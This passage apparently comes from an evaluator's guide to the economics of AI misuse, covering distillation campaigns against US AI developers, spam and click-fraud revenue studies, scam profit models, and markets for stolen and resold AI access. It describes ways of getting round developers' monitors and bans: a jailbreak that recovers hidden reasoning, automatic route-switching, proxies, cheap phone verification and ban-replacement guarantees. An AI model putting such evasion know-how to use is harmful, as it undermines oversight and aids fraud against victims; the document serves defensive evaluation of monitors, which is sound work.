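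Extortion requires a different chain. The attacker has to break into a computer, find or lock something valuable, make a threat and collect the payment. A model could help write the malicious code, sort through stolen files or draft the threat. The monitor could see any of these requests, but not an intrusion that the attacker carried out with other tools. The operators of CryptoLocker, a program that locked victims' files in 2013 and 2014, demanded payment in Bitcoin or prepaid cash vouchers. They didn't need a merchant account, so they didn't face the choke point that Levchenko and colleagues found for spam.

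### A chain for distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. It is common and legitimate, but some developers forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build a competitor. Some companies do so anyway to save on development costs.

According to Just Security, an online journal, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use. The two totals cover only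 the developer's end of the chain, not what the accounts cost or how much the companies saved.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The table combines the methods the agencies describe with the later links, which any copier would need.

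| Link | Methods | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Direct accounts, shared premium subscriptions, cloud providers, resellers | Good detail on direct accounts, less on traffic through intermediaries |
| Prompts | Questions that draw out reasoning, coding and other skills | The text, although each question may look ordinary |
| Collection | Automated requests that switch routes after a block | Volume and timing |
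| Quality checks | Tests for answers that the developer has deliberately made worse | The test questions, if the developer recognizes them |
| Training | Computing power and engineers | Nothing |
| Sales | Customers for the new model | The finished product |

The resellers include what the advisory calls "transfer stations," gray-market proxies that get around geographic restrictions and make requests harder to trace. They are support centers in this chain, and an evaluator can use their prices to estimate the cost of access.

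A monitor that looks for harmful content would miss most of this, because a request to fix a program is harmless whoever sends it. The signs are in the account activity. Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, lists several from the advisory, including use around the clock, logins to one account from many network addresses, and new accounts that reach their usage limit immediately. He notes that any one of these might be innocent and that companies with many programmers could trigger false alarms. Some prompts are more revealing, such as the jailbreaks described in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, which are meant to recover reasoning that the developer keeps hidden. After the model answers, the copier tells it to imagine how it reached the answer and describe the steps.

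It's harder to find a choke point here than in the spam chain, because the copier sells an ordinary product to ordinary customers and doesn't need a bank that tolerates crime. The access routes are also easy to replace if, as the agencies allege, the companies' systems switch automatically when one is blocked. Every route leads to one of a few American developers, so the developers together may be the choke point, though a single developer has less power. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the allegation that Moonshot drew on 18 American models, so losing one would not have ended its campaign.

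Copiers also need to keep their access. According to Paganini, the advisory claims that Moonshot redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at detecting distillation. If he is right, blocking a copier for six months could remove much of the value of what it had already taken.

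China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations, as Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and none of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. CyberScoop points out that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organizations over their training material.

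An evaluator can test a monitor against the alleged methods without deciding who used them, because any commercial copier could use them. But whether the copier is seeking a profit depends on who is paying. A company spending its own money should stop when copying costs more than it saves, while one with a state subsidy might continue at a loss. The agencies say that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness," which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed or funded them.

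### Questions to answer before estimating profit

The evaluator should be able to answer these questions from the finished chain:

- Who outside the criminal economy pays in the end? If nobody does, what expense does the attacker avoid?
- What does the attacker need at each link, who supplies it, and could the attacker do without the supplier?
- Which links does the AI model make cheaper or faster, and was any of them holding the scheme back?
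- Where does the monitor see text, where does it see only account activity, and where does it see nothing?
- Can the attacker do the most incriminating step by hand or with another model, and how much extra work would that take?
- What share of the business goes through the largest few providers at each link?
- What would it cost to replace each provider, and how much would the attacker lose in the meantime?
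- Where would the attacker go if this developer blocked every account?
- What would stop the scheme from growing to ten times its present size?
- Does the evidence for each link come from a test purchase, a seized record, a developer's report, an advertisement, an allegation or a guess?

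## Estimating what an attack earns

A finished value chain shows who pays the attacker in the end, and the evaluator then has to estimate how much. For a scheme that draws money from many people,

revenue = *N* · *c* · *v* · *s*.

*N* is the number of targets the attacker reaches, and *c* is the conversion rate, the fraction of them who buy, click or pay. *v* is the value of each conversion, and *s* is the share of it that the attacker keeps. If a scammer reaches 100,000 people, one in 10,000 pays $500, and the scammer keeps 40 percent after paying partners, the scammer's revenue is $2,000.

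The conversion rate is usually the hardest term to guess. In 2008, Joshua Corman of IBM reportedly claimed that spam from Storm, a single network of hijacked computers, was earning "millions and millions of dollars every day." Nobody had data to check this until researchers infiltrated Storm.

### Counting sales from inside a spam network

Storm's master servers sent email templates and address lists to proxy machines, which passed them on to the worker machines that sent the spam. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infected eight of their own machines so that they would become proxies. They then changed the instructions passing through so that the links in the spam led to their copy of an online pharmacy. Storm would have sent the emails anyway, and the copy collected no card details. Anyone who clicked "Checkout" got an error page, and the researchers counted the click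 as a sale.

The researchers did the same with emails about a fake electronic postcard, which Storm used to trick people into installing its software. Visitors to the researchers' version got a harmless program, and running it counted as a conversion.

| Stage | Pharmacy emails | Postcard emails |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 |
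| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Conversions | 28 | 316 |

The pharmacy made one sale per 12.4 million addresses, and the 28 orders totaled $2,731.88 over 26 days. Kanich and colleagues estimated that their proxies handled about 1.5 percent of Storm, which implies that the whole pharmacy campaign brought in about $9,500 per day it ran, or $3.5 million in a year without pauses. That is substantial revenue, but Corman's figure was at least 200 times too high.

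A conversion rate can't be reused without knowing its denominator. The pharmacy sold to one address in 12.4 million but to one visitor in 376, so applying the second rate to the number of emails would overestimate sales 33,000-fold. The yearly revenue estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only 28 sales. If the buyers acted independently, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about $2.3 million to $5 million.

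The third caution, which Kanich and colleagues stress most, is that their rates may not hold for any other campaign. Although the same network sent both sets of emails within a few weeks, their table shows that the postcard emails had 47 times the pharmacy's conversion rate, but only 1.5 times as many visits per address. People who will click on a link and run a free program often won't pay $100. An evaluator who learns that AI-written phishing emails get 50 percent more clicks therefore can't conclude that they earn 50 percent more money.

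### What the criminals' own books show

Kanich and colleagues could only guess how much of the revenue was profit. Better evidence appeared when two rival Russian pharmacy businesses hacked each other and both sides' records leaked. In *PharmaLeaks* (2012), McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues analyzed the records of three affiliate programs, which pay spammers and other advertisers a commission on sales. The records covered four years at GlavMed and its sister program SpamIt and one year at RX-Promotion, with more than $185 million in sales. The researchers had bought from all three programs for earlier studies and found every one of those orders in the right database, which is good evidence that the records were real.

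The ledgers allow a fuller estimate of *v*. An average order was worth about $115 at GlavMed and $135 at SpamIt. Repeat orders made up 27 and 38 percent of revenue, respectively, which an estimate based on first orders alone, as in *Spamalytics*, would have missed. But about 9 percent of orders never led to a completed payment, and refunds took roughly another 3 to 6 percent of sales.

The ledgers also made it possible to check an indirect method that some of the same researchers had used before. They had placed two orders some time apart and treated the difference between the order numbers as the number of orders placed in between. This overcounted because some customers abandoned their carts and some cards failed. True order volume was 8 to 35 percent lower. But the researchers had also assumed an average order of $100, which was too low, and the two errors nearly canceled. The revenue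 estimates were within 6 percent for GlavMed and 13 percent for SpamIt. Fixing only one of the errors could have made them worse. An evaluator could use this method on a shop that sells AI accounts if the shop numbers its orders in sequence, but the count would probably include some sales that were never completed.

For *s*, the best evidence is RX-Promotion's balance sheet for March to September 2010. Of every $100 that customers paid:

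| Where the money went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Commissions to affiliates | $38.10 |
| Drugs and shipping | $17.60 |
| Payment processing | $13.20 |
| Other direct costs | $1.90 |
| Staff, servers, domains, fines and other overheads | $12.80 |
| Profit for the owners | $16.30 |

According to chat logs from GlavMed and SpamIt, their owners made a profit of 10 to 20 percent. Profits varied a lot from month to month. RX-Promotion lost money in at least one month, while it could not process card payments for controlled drugs, and made a profit of more than 30 percent in its best month.

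### Why gross revenue overstates the motive

Affiliates and owners each decided whether to take part based on their own share of the sales. Of every $100, affiliates received about $38, from which they had to pay for sending the spam, and the owners kept about $16. A control that cost affiliates $40 per $100 of sales would drive them out, even though the scheme's gross revenue would still look attractive. The evaluator should therefore work out *s* separately for each person whose departure would end the scheme.

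Averages are also misleading, because a few people earn most of the money. The top 10 percent of affiliates brought in 75 to 90 percent of each program's revenue. The median affiliate earned $292 a year at GlavMed, $428 at RX-Promotion and $3,320 at SpamIt, which admitted affiliates by invitation. The top five each earned over $1 million within twelve months. The highest earner made $4.6 million and advertised on the web rather than by email.

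Modeling a newcomer and an established operator separately is better than modeling one "average" attacker, who would resemble almost no real one. A monitor that adds $1,000 a year in costs would make GlavMed not worthwhile for its median affiliate but would have little effect on its top earners. If the top earners also do most of the harm, which seems likely when harm rises with sales, deterring the typical attacker prevents little of it.

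The ledgers also allow a rough check on the Storm estimate. Kanich and colleagues assumed that Storm's operators kept half of the sales, or about $1.75 million a year. According to McCoy and colleagues, the operator of Storm and a second spam network received only $169,000 for directly advertising SpamIt's stores. The gap shows how far an attacker's recorded income can fall below an outsider's estimate based on sales. It doesn't refute the Storm estimate, because the operator may have worked for other programs or rented the machines to other spammers.

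Prices for criminal services can also reveal a mistaken revenue estimate. At the market rate of just under $80 per million emails, sending the 350 million pharmacy emails would have cost more than $25,000, about nine times what they brought in. Because the Storm botnet kept sending them, Kanich and colleagues inferred that its operators were advertising for themselves and not paying retail prices. When a calculation implies that a long-running scheme loses money, the evaluator has probably misunderstood who carries out each part of it.

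### Click fraud: who pays whom

In click fraud, the money passes through more intermediaries before it reaches the criminal. An advertiser pays an ad network, such as Google's, each time someone clicks on its ad. The network typically keeps 30 percent and passes 70 percent to the publisher, the website or app that showed the ad. Publishers can also supply ads to smaller publishers and keep a cut of their earnings. The fraudster gets paid for fake clicks by posing as a publisher or selling visitors to one.

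Ad networks reduce *v* with a discount called smart pricing. Suppose two publishers each send an advertiser 100 real visitors, 10 of whom buy something, and one publisher adds 100 fake clicks. Its conversion rate is then 5 percent instead of 10, so the network halves the price of that publisher's clicks. If the initial price was $1 per click, each publisher generates $100, and the fake clicks earn nothing. Real smart pricing is less exact, and some fraudsters fake the purchase signals too. Still, a defender can take away the profit without identifying any fraudulent clicks.

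Pearce, Dave and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess*, estimated the losses from ZeroAccess, a network of about 1.9 million hijacked computers. It clicked on ads in hidden browser windows and redirected people's searches to advertisers' sites. On December 5, 2013, Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that directed the fraud. The researchers used the seizure as a natural experiment, searching a major ad network's data for sellers of traffic whose clicks collapsed at the hour of the seizure.

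A collapse was not enough by itself, since an honest seller's clicks also drop when an advertiser's budget runs out. So the researchers also checked what share of each seller's clicks had come from parts of the Internet with infected computers, and whether clicks returned when the criminals sent out replacement software a few hours later. They identified 54 sellers whose traffic came mainly from ZeroAccess. The loss estimate builds on those 54 in four steps:

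1. The 54 sellers generated over 100,000 clicks a day.
2. Many smaller or mixed sellers looked suspicious, so the researchers doubled the figure for this ad network.
3. Of 1,766 ad links that they collected from ZeroAccess, 367 passed through this network, so they multiplied by five to cover the others. That gave a million clicks a day.
4. The clicks cost advertisers 10 to 30 cents each after smart pricing. At 10 cents, the loss was about $100,000 a day.

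Only the first step of the estimate is a direct count. Without the two multipliers, the estimate would be $10,000 a day, and with the higher price it would be $300,000 a day. Pearce and colleagues call their figure a best guess, though it roughly matches a security company's earlier estimate of up to $2.7 million a month.

Even an exact figure would have measured only what advertisers lost, and the researchers could not tell how much of that money reached the people who ran ZeroAccess. If the ad network and two other intermediaries each kept 30 percent of what they received, about $34,000 of the $100,000 would be left. Some chains passed through as many as 13 web domains. Victims' losses are often the only figure available for a crime, and an evaluator who uses them to estimate an attacker's revenue should at least subtract the intermediaries' cuts.

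An AI developer could borrow the method when it closes a large group of accounts at once. A cooperating dating site could check which profiles stop sending messages within the hour, and payments to those profiles would give a rough idea of what the accounts had been earning.

### Looking for returns that are too high

Revenue estimates can help catch attackers as well as predict them. Dave, Guha and Zhang (2013) argue in *ViceROI* that a fraudulent publisher risks losing its income and being prosecuted, so fraud is worthwhile only if it pays better than honest publishing. Fraudsters should therefore show unusually high returns, whatever technique they use.

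An ad network can't see a publisher's costs, so ViceROI uses revenue per user as a stand-in for the return on investment. It works as follows:

1. For each publisher, it adds up the revenue from each user's clicks and takes the logarithm.
2. It sorts these values and records 100 evenly spaced points, which describe the publisher's whole distribution. A fraudster who mixes real visitors with fake ones may have an ordinary average but will still have a strange distribution.
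3. It compares the points with the average for publishers known to be honest and adds up the differences.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, it flags the publisher and discounts clicks from the part of the distribution that looks wrong.

Dave and colleagues tested ViceROI on three weeks of records from a large ad network, covering millions of users. With the threshold set so that 0.5 percent of valid clicks would go unpaid, it caught 23.6 percent of fraudulent clicks. Only one of the network's nearly one hundred existing filters performed better overall, and it targeted a single known attack. ViceROI found at least six kinds of fraud, including one the network had never seen.

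A fraudster can escape detection by earning no more per user than an honest publisher. Dave and colleagues argue that this removes the reason to commit fraud, but this assumes that the fraudster could have earned the same money honestly. Someone whose website nobody wants to visit could not, and may be content with ordinary returns from fraud. The profit condition depends on the fraudster's own best alternative, which may pay much less than an honest publisher earns.

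The same reasoning applies to accounts on an AI service. Suppose an account costs $100 to replace and has a 10 percent chance of being banned each day. Misuse has to bring in $10 a day more than safe use to cover the expected loss. The attacker therefore has good reason to use the account as heavily as possible while it lasts, which would explain why US agencies list new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit as a sign of distillation. The developer can't see what its customers earn, but it can compare usage per account with that of customers it trusts. Heavy use can be innocent, so the comparison works better for choosing accounts to review than for banning them automatically.

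### Attackers also pay for false positives

So far, the targets who don't convert have cost the attacker almost nothing. That is true of an unopened email. It isn't true of someone who answers a scammer, exchanges messages for two weeks and then refuses to pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats such people as the attacker's false positives. A simple version of the calculation is

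profit = *N* · [*d* · *t* · *G* − (1 − *d*) · *f* · *C*].

The density *d* is the fraction of people who would eventually pay. The attacker pursues a fraction *t* of those people and gains *G* from each, but also pursues a fraction *f* of everyone else and wastes *C* on each. The attack makes money only if

*t* / *f* > [(1 − *d*) / *d*] · (*C* / *G*).

Suppose a victim is worth $1,000 to a scammer and a wasted correspondence costs $10 in labor. If one person in 1,000 would pay, the scammer must be about 10 times as likely to pursue someone who would pay as someone who wouldn't, just to break even. If one in 10,000 would pay, the scammer must be about 100 times as likely.

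As the density of vulnerable people falls, the attacker has to be choosier about whom to target, and so passes over more people who would have paid. The number of victims therefore falls faster than the density. Herley gives an example in which a tenfold drop in density leads to a thousandfold drop in victims found. Multiplying the number of vulnerable people by the average loss can thus greatly overstate what a scam could earn.

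Herley uses this to explain why scammers tell a story so well known that most people laugh at it. The initial email costs almost nothing, and the expense begins when somebody replies. An absurd email puts off nearly everyone who would have become suspicious later. Quoted in Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam*, he says that a more believable email would almost certainly attract more replies, including more from people who would pay, but would make less profit overall.

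Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps beginners send the Nigerian emails because the format is cheap and familiar, and mostly fail, while a smaller number of better emails earn more. This is a fair criticism of Herley's explanation for the emails, but the arithmetic of false positives doesn't depend on that explanation, since any scammer who answers replies by hand spends time on people who never pay.

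If a language model handles the correspondence and cuts the cost of a wasted conversation from $10 to 10 cents, the scammer in the first example can profitably answer everyone who replies. The model's main contribution would then be revenue from people the scammer used to ignore, even if it were no more persuasive than a human. Scammers would also have less use for absurd stories, so a rise in believable opening messages would be weak evidence that correspondence had become cheap.

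### The extra revenue from an AI model

A scam that uses an AI model and earns $32,000 doesn't give the scammer a $32,000 reason to get past that model's monitor. The scammer could have used something else. What matters is

added revenue = revenue with the model − revenue with the next best tool.

In this example, a scammer reaches 10,000 people, makes $500 from each victim and keeps 40 percent after paying partners. The conversion rates below are invented. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor how people use it.

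| Tool | Conversion rate | Scammer's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 1.0% | $20,000 |
| Open-weight model | 1.5% | $30,000 |
| Monitored model | 1.6% | $32,000 |

For a scammer who can run the open-weight model, the monitored model adds $2,000. If the tools otherwise cost the same, that is the most this scammer should spend on evading the monitor. A scammer who can't run the open-weight model would fall back on templates, and so should be willing to spend up to $12,000. A monitor that imposes $5,000 in costs will therefore deter the more skilled scammer but not the less skilled one. It will also do little for the skilled scammer's victims, who will lose almost as much when the scammer switches to the open-weight model.

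A better open-weight model reduces the incentive to attack the monitored one, and a better monitored model increases it.

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues searched the same set of Enron emails with a conventional tool and a language model, which is a useful pattern for measuring the gain. The model found roughly 300 more passwords. The experiment did not measure what passwords sell for, but at an assumed price of $1 each, the extra ones would add $300 in revenue, before subtracting the model's higher running cost.

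A test for extortion could use the same design. The evaluator would give realistic but fake company files to a search tool, an open-weight model and the model under test, and count how many documents each finds that a company would pay to keep private. Finding more of these documents might raise the ransom, but not proportionally, because a victim pays once for the whole collection.

Fraud is harder to test because conversions are rare. An evaluator could randomly assign volunteers to receive messages from one of the tools and record how many go as far as a mock payment. The experiment would need about 240,000 people per group to distinguish a rate of 1.6 percent from 1.5 percent by the usual statistical standards (an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level). About 1,500 per group would be enough to detect a doubling from 1.5 to 3 percent. Experiments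 of a realistic size can therefore rule out a large gain in persuasion but not a small one. Counting replies or clicks would give more data, but clicks can be a poor predictor of payments, as the postcard emails show.

It may be easier to measure how many more people a scammer can handle, by counting the conversations one worker can keep going at once with each tool. But the increase raises earnings only if the rest of the operation can keep up. If a scam finds 10 paying victims a week and its helpers can receive 12 payments a week, doubling the number of victims adds only two payments.

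Each of the four terms in the final estimate will be uncertain. If each could be off by a factor of two in either direction, revenue could be off by a factor of 16 in the worst case, or about four if the errors are independent. The evaluator should calculate profit across the whole revenue range and check whether the attack would be profitable at the high end, because underestimating revenue makes a monitor seem better at deterring attacks than it is.

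## Estimating what an attack costs

A scheme is worthwhile only if it earns more than it costs to run, so the evaluator also has to estimate what the attacker spends. The prices that honest customers pay are a poor guide, because in 2026 criminals could buy access to leading AI models at discounts of up to 97 percent. Those models could also do work that criminals used to pay people for.

### Fixed costs and costs per attempt

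Most of an attacker's spending falls under seven headings.

| Cost line | What the attacker pays for | What makes the cost grow |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Software, scripts, a working jailbreak | Little; mostly paid once |
| Accounts | Registration and phone verification | Number of accounts |
| Model access | Subscriptions or tokens | Number of requests, or months |
| Proxies | Network addresses that hide the attacker's own | Number of addresses, and months |
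| Labor | The attacker's time and hired help | Set-up work, then number of attempts |
| Losses to bans | New accounts, lost credit, interrupted work | Number of bans |
| Cash-out fees | Helpers and payment services | Revenue |

Written as a formula,

cost = *F* + *n* · (*m* + *w* + *b* · *A*) + *k* · *R*.

The attacker pays a fixed cost *F* before the first attempt and makes *n* attempts. Each attempt costs *m* for model access and proxies and *w* for labor, and has a probability *b* of causing a ban, which costs *A*. Cashing out takes a share *k* of the revenue *R*. An evaluator who has already subtracted payments to partners from the revenue should set *k* to zero to avoid counting the same fee twice.

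Suppose an attacker spends $500 on tools and then makes 10,000 attempts. Each attempt costs 1 cent for model access and 2 cents for labor. One in 200 attempts also loses the attacker a $4 account, which adds an average of 2 cents per attempt. Excluding cash-out fees, the total is $1,000, or an average of 10 cents per attempt, though each additional attempt costs only 5 cents.

Suppose an attacker's tools cost $500, each attempt costs another 5 cents, and an attempt brings in 7 cents on average. A newcomer who plans 10,000 attempts would lose $300 and shouldn't start, but someone who already owns the tools makes 2 cents on every further attempt and should carry on. An evaluator who uses only the newcomer's average cost of 10 cents per attempt would wrongly predict that the established attacker stops too. For the same reason, a control that makes tools more expensive keeps out newcomers but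 doesn't affect established attackers until their tools stop working.

To interpret an item's price, the evaluator also needs to know how long the item lasts. Thomas and colleagues note that a CAPTCHA solution works once, a hijacked account works until its owner takes it back, and a kit for breaking into web browsers works until people install the updates that defeat it. A $5 account that survives 500 requests adds 1 cent to the cost of each request, while a $1 account that survives ten adds 10 cents.

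Cash-out fees are the hardest cost to estimate. Thomas and colleagues call cash-out opaque to researchers. They describe a theft in which seven people in New York used copied bank cards to withdraw more than $45 million within hours, but outsiders don't know what share they kept. The pharmacy business RX-Promotion spent about 13 percent of its sales on payment processing. That is a reasonable lower limit for a scammer, because RX-Promotion's customers were willing buyers, while a scammer's helpers handle money that the victim or the bank may try to get back.

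### What criminal services cost, in 2015 and now

Thomas and colleagues collected prices from earlier studies and from their own checks of underground shops. Some of them are:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs | $1–2 |
| 1,000 text-message verifications | $200 |
| 1,000 Twitter accounts | $1–20 |
| 1,000 Hotmail accounts | $4–30 |
| 1,000 phone-verified Google accounts | $80–500 |
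| 150 proxies for a month | $25 |
| 15,000–30,000 proxy addresses for a month | $250 |
| One English article for a blog | $2–4 |
| License for a browser exploit kit, one year | $1,500 |

These prices are out of date, but they show which expenses were large and which were small. A Twitter account cost at most 2 cents. The phone-verified accounts cost far more, mainly because somebody had to supply a phone number. Bulk buyers also paid much less per unit than small buyers. A proxy address cost about 17 cents a month in the small package and less than 2 cents in the large one, although the large package came with restrictions on use. A researcher who buys ten of an item will therefore tend to overestimate what a large operation pays.

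The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives more recent figures for phone verification. It introduces an index that tracks the price of passing a text-message check on more than 500 platforms, by country. The researchers identified 17 sellers, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and use four of them at a time to calculate the index. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. Prices also varied by platform, from about 10 cents for X and Instagram to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

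The 2015 price of $200 per thousand was 20 cents per verification, so the typical cost in a cheap country has stayed below a dollar for a decade. An AI developer that accepts phone numbers from anywhere should assume that attackers will pay the price in the cheapest country. To create an account, the attacker may also need an email address, a proxy and a few minutes of somebody's time.

The researchers also tried the service themselves. Verifying a fake American Facebook account worked 21 percent of the time with one large seller and more than 90 percent of the time with another. Much of the difference came from whether the seller used real SIM cards or virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognize. Suppose both sellers charge 26 cents and neither gives refunds. A working verification then costs about $1.24 from the first seller and 29 cents from the second. The calculation is

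cost per working item = price / fraction that work.

Heavy demand can also raise prices. In the month before national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp. These increases are small, but an attacker who needs 100,000 accounts in one country within a week may not get all of them at today's price.

### CAPTCHA solving and the choice between tools and labor

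The best early study of an attacker's costs is *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010). Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought CAPTCHA-solving software, hired solving services, and signed up as workers for those services. They also interviewed the owner of one service, whom they call Mr. E, and checked his statements against their own measurements.

An advertisement from 2006 implied a price of about $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved by people, and by 2010 the lowest retail price was $1 per thousand. One service at that price charged only for correct answers, according to Krebs on Security (2010). The security company F5 took a job with a solving service and received about $0.0004 per answer, which would come to $1.92 for an eight-hour day at one answer every six seconds.

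Motoyama and colleagues explain why software didn't win out over paid workers, even though it costs almost nothing per attempt. Suppose that a program costs $10,000 to write and solves 30 percent of the puzzles it attempts, and that workers charge 50 cents per thousand solved. The program has to solve 20 million puzzles, and so attempt more than 65 million, before it is cheaper than the workers. Websites could change their puzzles long before that. After news spread of a program that solved puzzles from reCaptcha, a widely used service, reCaptcha changed its puzzles within about six weeks, and the author never updated the program. Mr. E also called software "a big waste of time" after trying it.

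A low success rate also caused problems beyond the price of the failed attempts. Many forums blocked a network address after five to seven wrong answers, and websites could tell from a drop in the overall success rate that somebody was using software.

A jailbreak is a fixed cost of the same sort. If one costs $2,000 and lasts for 10,000 successful requests, it adds 20 cents to the cost of each. An attacker who would otherwise pay a person 50 cents to write each message should buy it. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after 2,000 successful requests, it adds $1 to each, and the attacker should pay the person instead.

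Motoyama and colleagues acknowledged that a technical breakthrough could make software a better choice than people. AI models now read images well, so an evaluator should reuse the study's calculation rather than its conclusion that people are cheaper.

CAPTCHA solving was part of a wider labor market. *Dirty Jobs*, by Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, examines more than seven years of postings on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelancing site. Creating accounts was among the largest categories of abusive jobs. Evaluators can find wages on such sites without using criminal forums.

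### The market in stolen and resold AI access

Criminals now sell access to AI models much as they sell email accounts. Some of this access is stolen by malware, which can copy saved login sessions and API keys (the secret strings a developer uses to identify which customer to bill) from a victim's computer. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) examined one collection of stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of working login sessions for AI companies and other technology firms, along with dozens of working keys. Thieves also find keys that programmers have accidentally left in public code.

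Resellers also get access through promotions. Cloud companies give new customers free credit, and startups can apply for much more, up to $350,000 from Google. *Free tokens for sale* (2026), by the login-software company Okta, describes resellers who collect this credit across many accounts and sell it on. One of them, Poison Claude, says on its website that it relies on bonus credit such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud service offers. A configuration error on the site revealed 872 active users. Other sources of access include stolen credit cards, disputed card payments and companies' unprotected customer-service chatbots, according to Willison's (2026) summary of an investigation of the Chinese market.

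The thief and the seller are often different people. Google's security researchers use the term "LLM Mixers" for services that pool stolen access, measure each subscriber's use and hide where requests come from. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) summarizes their findings about one such service, Jet Night, which offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Google also reported, in connection with Jet Night, that one attacker made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours.

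The owner of the stolen key gets the bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports fraudulent charges of hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to David, some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and several victims had never used the AI service, which the thieves had switched on with a stolen cloud key. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a Million Requests in 8 Hours"), contrasts the $60 plan with a victim's bill of nearly $1 million. Okta describes three more cases, with losses of nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000.

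Two further reports help with estimating prices. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the security firm Bitsight's study of 16 criminal forums. *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* ("Hackers Target the AI 'Gold Mine'"), by 龙, relays a *Financial Times* interview with John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's group.

| Offer | Asking price | Discount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
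| Subscriptions and bundles of requests | 10–30% of the official price | 70–90% | Okta |
| Claude tokens from Poison Claude | 5–15% of the official price | 85–95% | Okta |
| A million input tokens for GLM, a Chinese model | $0.053, officially $1.12 | 95% | Pogorelec |
| Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on dark-web markets | As little as 3% of the official price | Up to 97% | 龙 |
| Jet Night's unlimited plan | About $60 a month | Depends on use | David |

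Some sellers also guarantee the access. If the AI company bans the account, the seller supplies a new one free of charge.

### Why official prices overstate the attacker's costs

The attacker in the earlier example spends 5 cents per attempt: 1 cent on model access, 2 on labor and 2 on banned accounts. If this attacker buys resold access at a 90 percent discount, model access falls to 0.1 cents. If the seller also replaces banned accounts, the attacker no longer pays for them but still loses time waiting for replacements. An attempt then costs 2.1 cents, nearly all of it for labor.

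The guarantee also shields the attacker from some of the cost of bans. If the developer doubles the ban rate, an attacker who opens accounts personally pays another 2 cents per attempt, while a buyer with a guarantee pays nothing extra until the seller raises the price. The seller spreads the cost of bans over all the customers, including those who do nothing to attract attention. An evaluator who models only the person sending the harmful requests would therefore overestimate how much bans deter that person.

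Flat fees have a similar effect. A Jet Night subscriber who sends 6,000 requests a month pays 1 cent per request, and one who sends 60,000 pays a tenth of a cent. Another attempt adds nothing to the subscriber's bill for model access, so a blocked request gives them no financial reason to stop unless it wastes labor.

The victims' bills that reach the news are poor evidence of what attackers spend or earn, because they count stolen requests at the official price, which neither the thief nor the subscribers paid. If a reseller had 900 subscribers at $60 a month, it would take in $54,000 a month, and it could easily run up bills many times larger for its victims.

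Resold access has hidden costs too, because the buyer may not get what the seller advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs," unofficial services that claim to pass requests to well-known models. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested three popular ones in depth. Of 24 connections they checked, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from the way it answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the unofficial ones. The identification test is probabilistic, and three services can't represent the whole market, but a buyer clearly risks paying for one model and getting another.

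Even with that risk, genuine access costs less than the official price. If access costs 10 percent of the official price and only 54 percent of connections are genuine, genuine access costs about 19 percent. The buyer also has to spend time finding out which connections are genuine. Four of the 17 services closed during Zhang and colleagues' study, so some customers probably lost money they had paid in advance.

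A reseller may even charge less than it pays for access. Okta notes that resellers can read everything that passes through their systems and can sell customers' prompts or use the answers to train other models. A low price therefore doesn't prove that stolen accounts are plentiful.

### What AI does to the cost of labor

Once access is cheap, labor becomes the largest cost per attempt, and AI models reduce it more directly than any other cost. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) measured the cost of having a model write phishing emails tailored to individual people. They produced 105 emails with each of five older models, recorded the tokens and time used, and put the cost at $0.002 to $0.004 per email.

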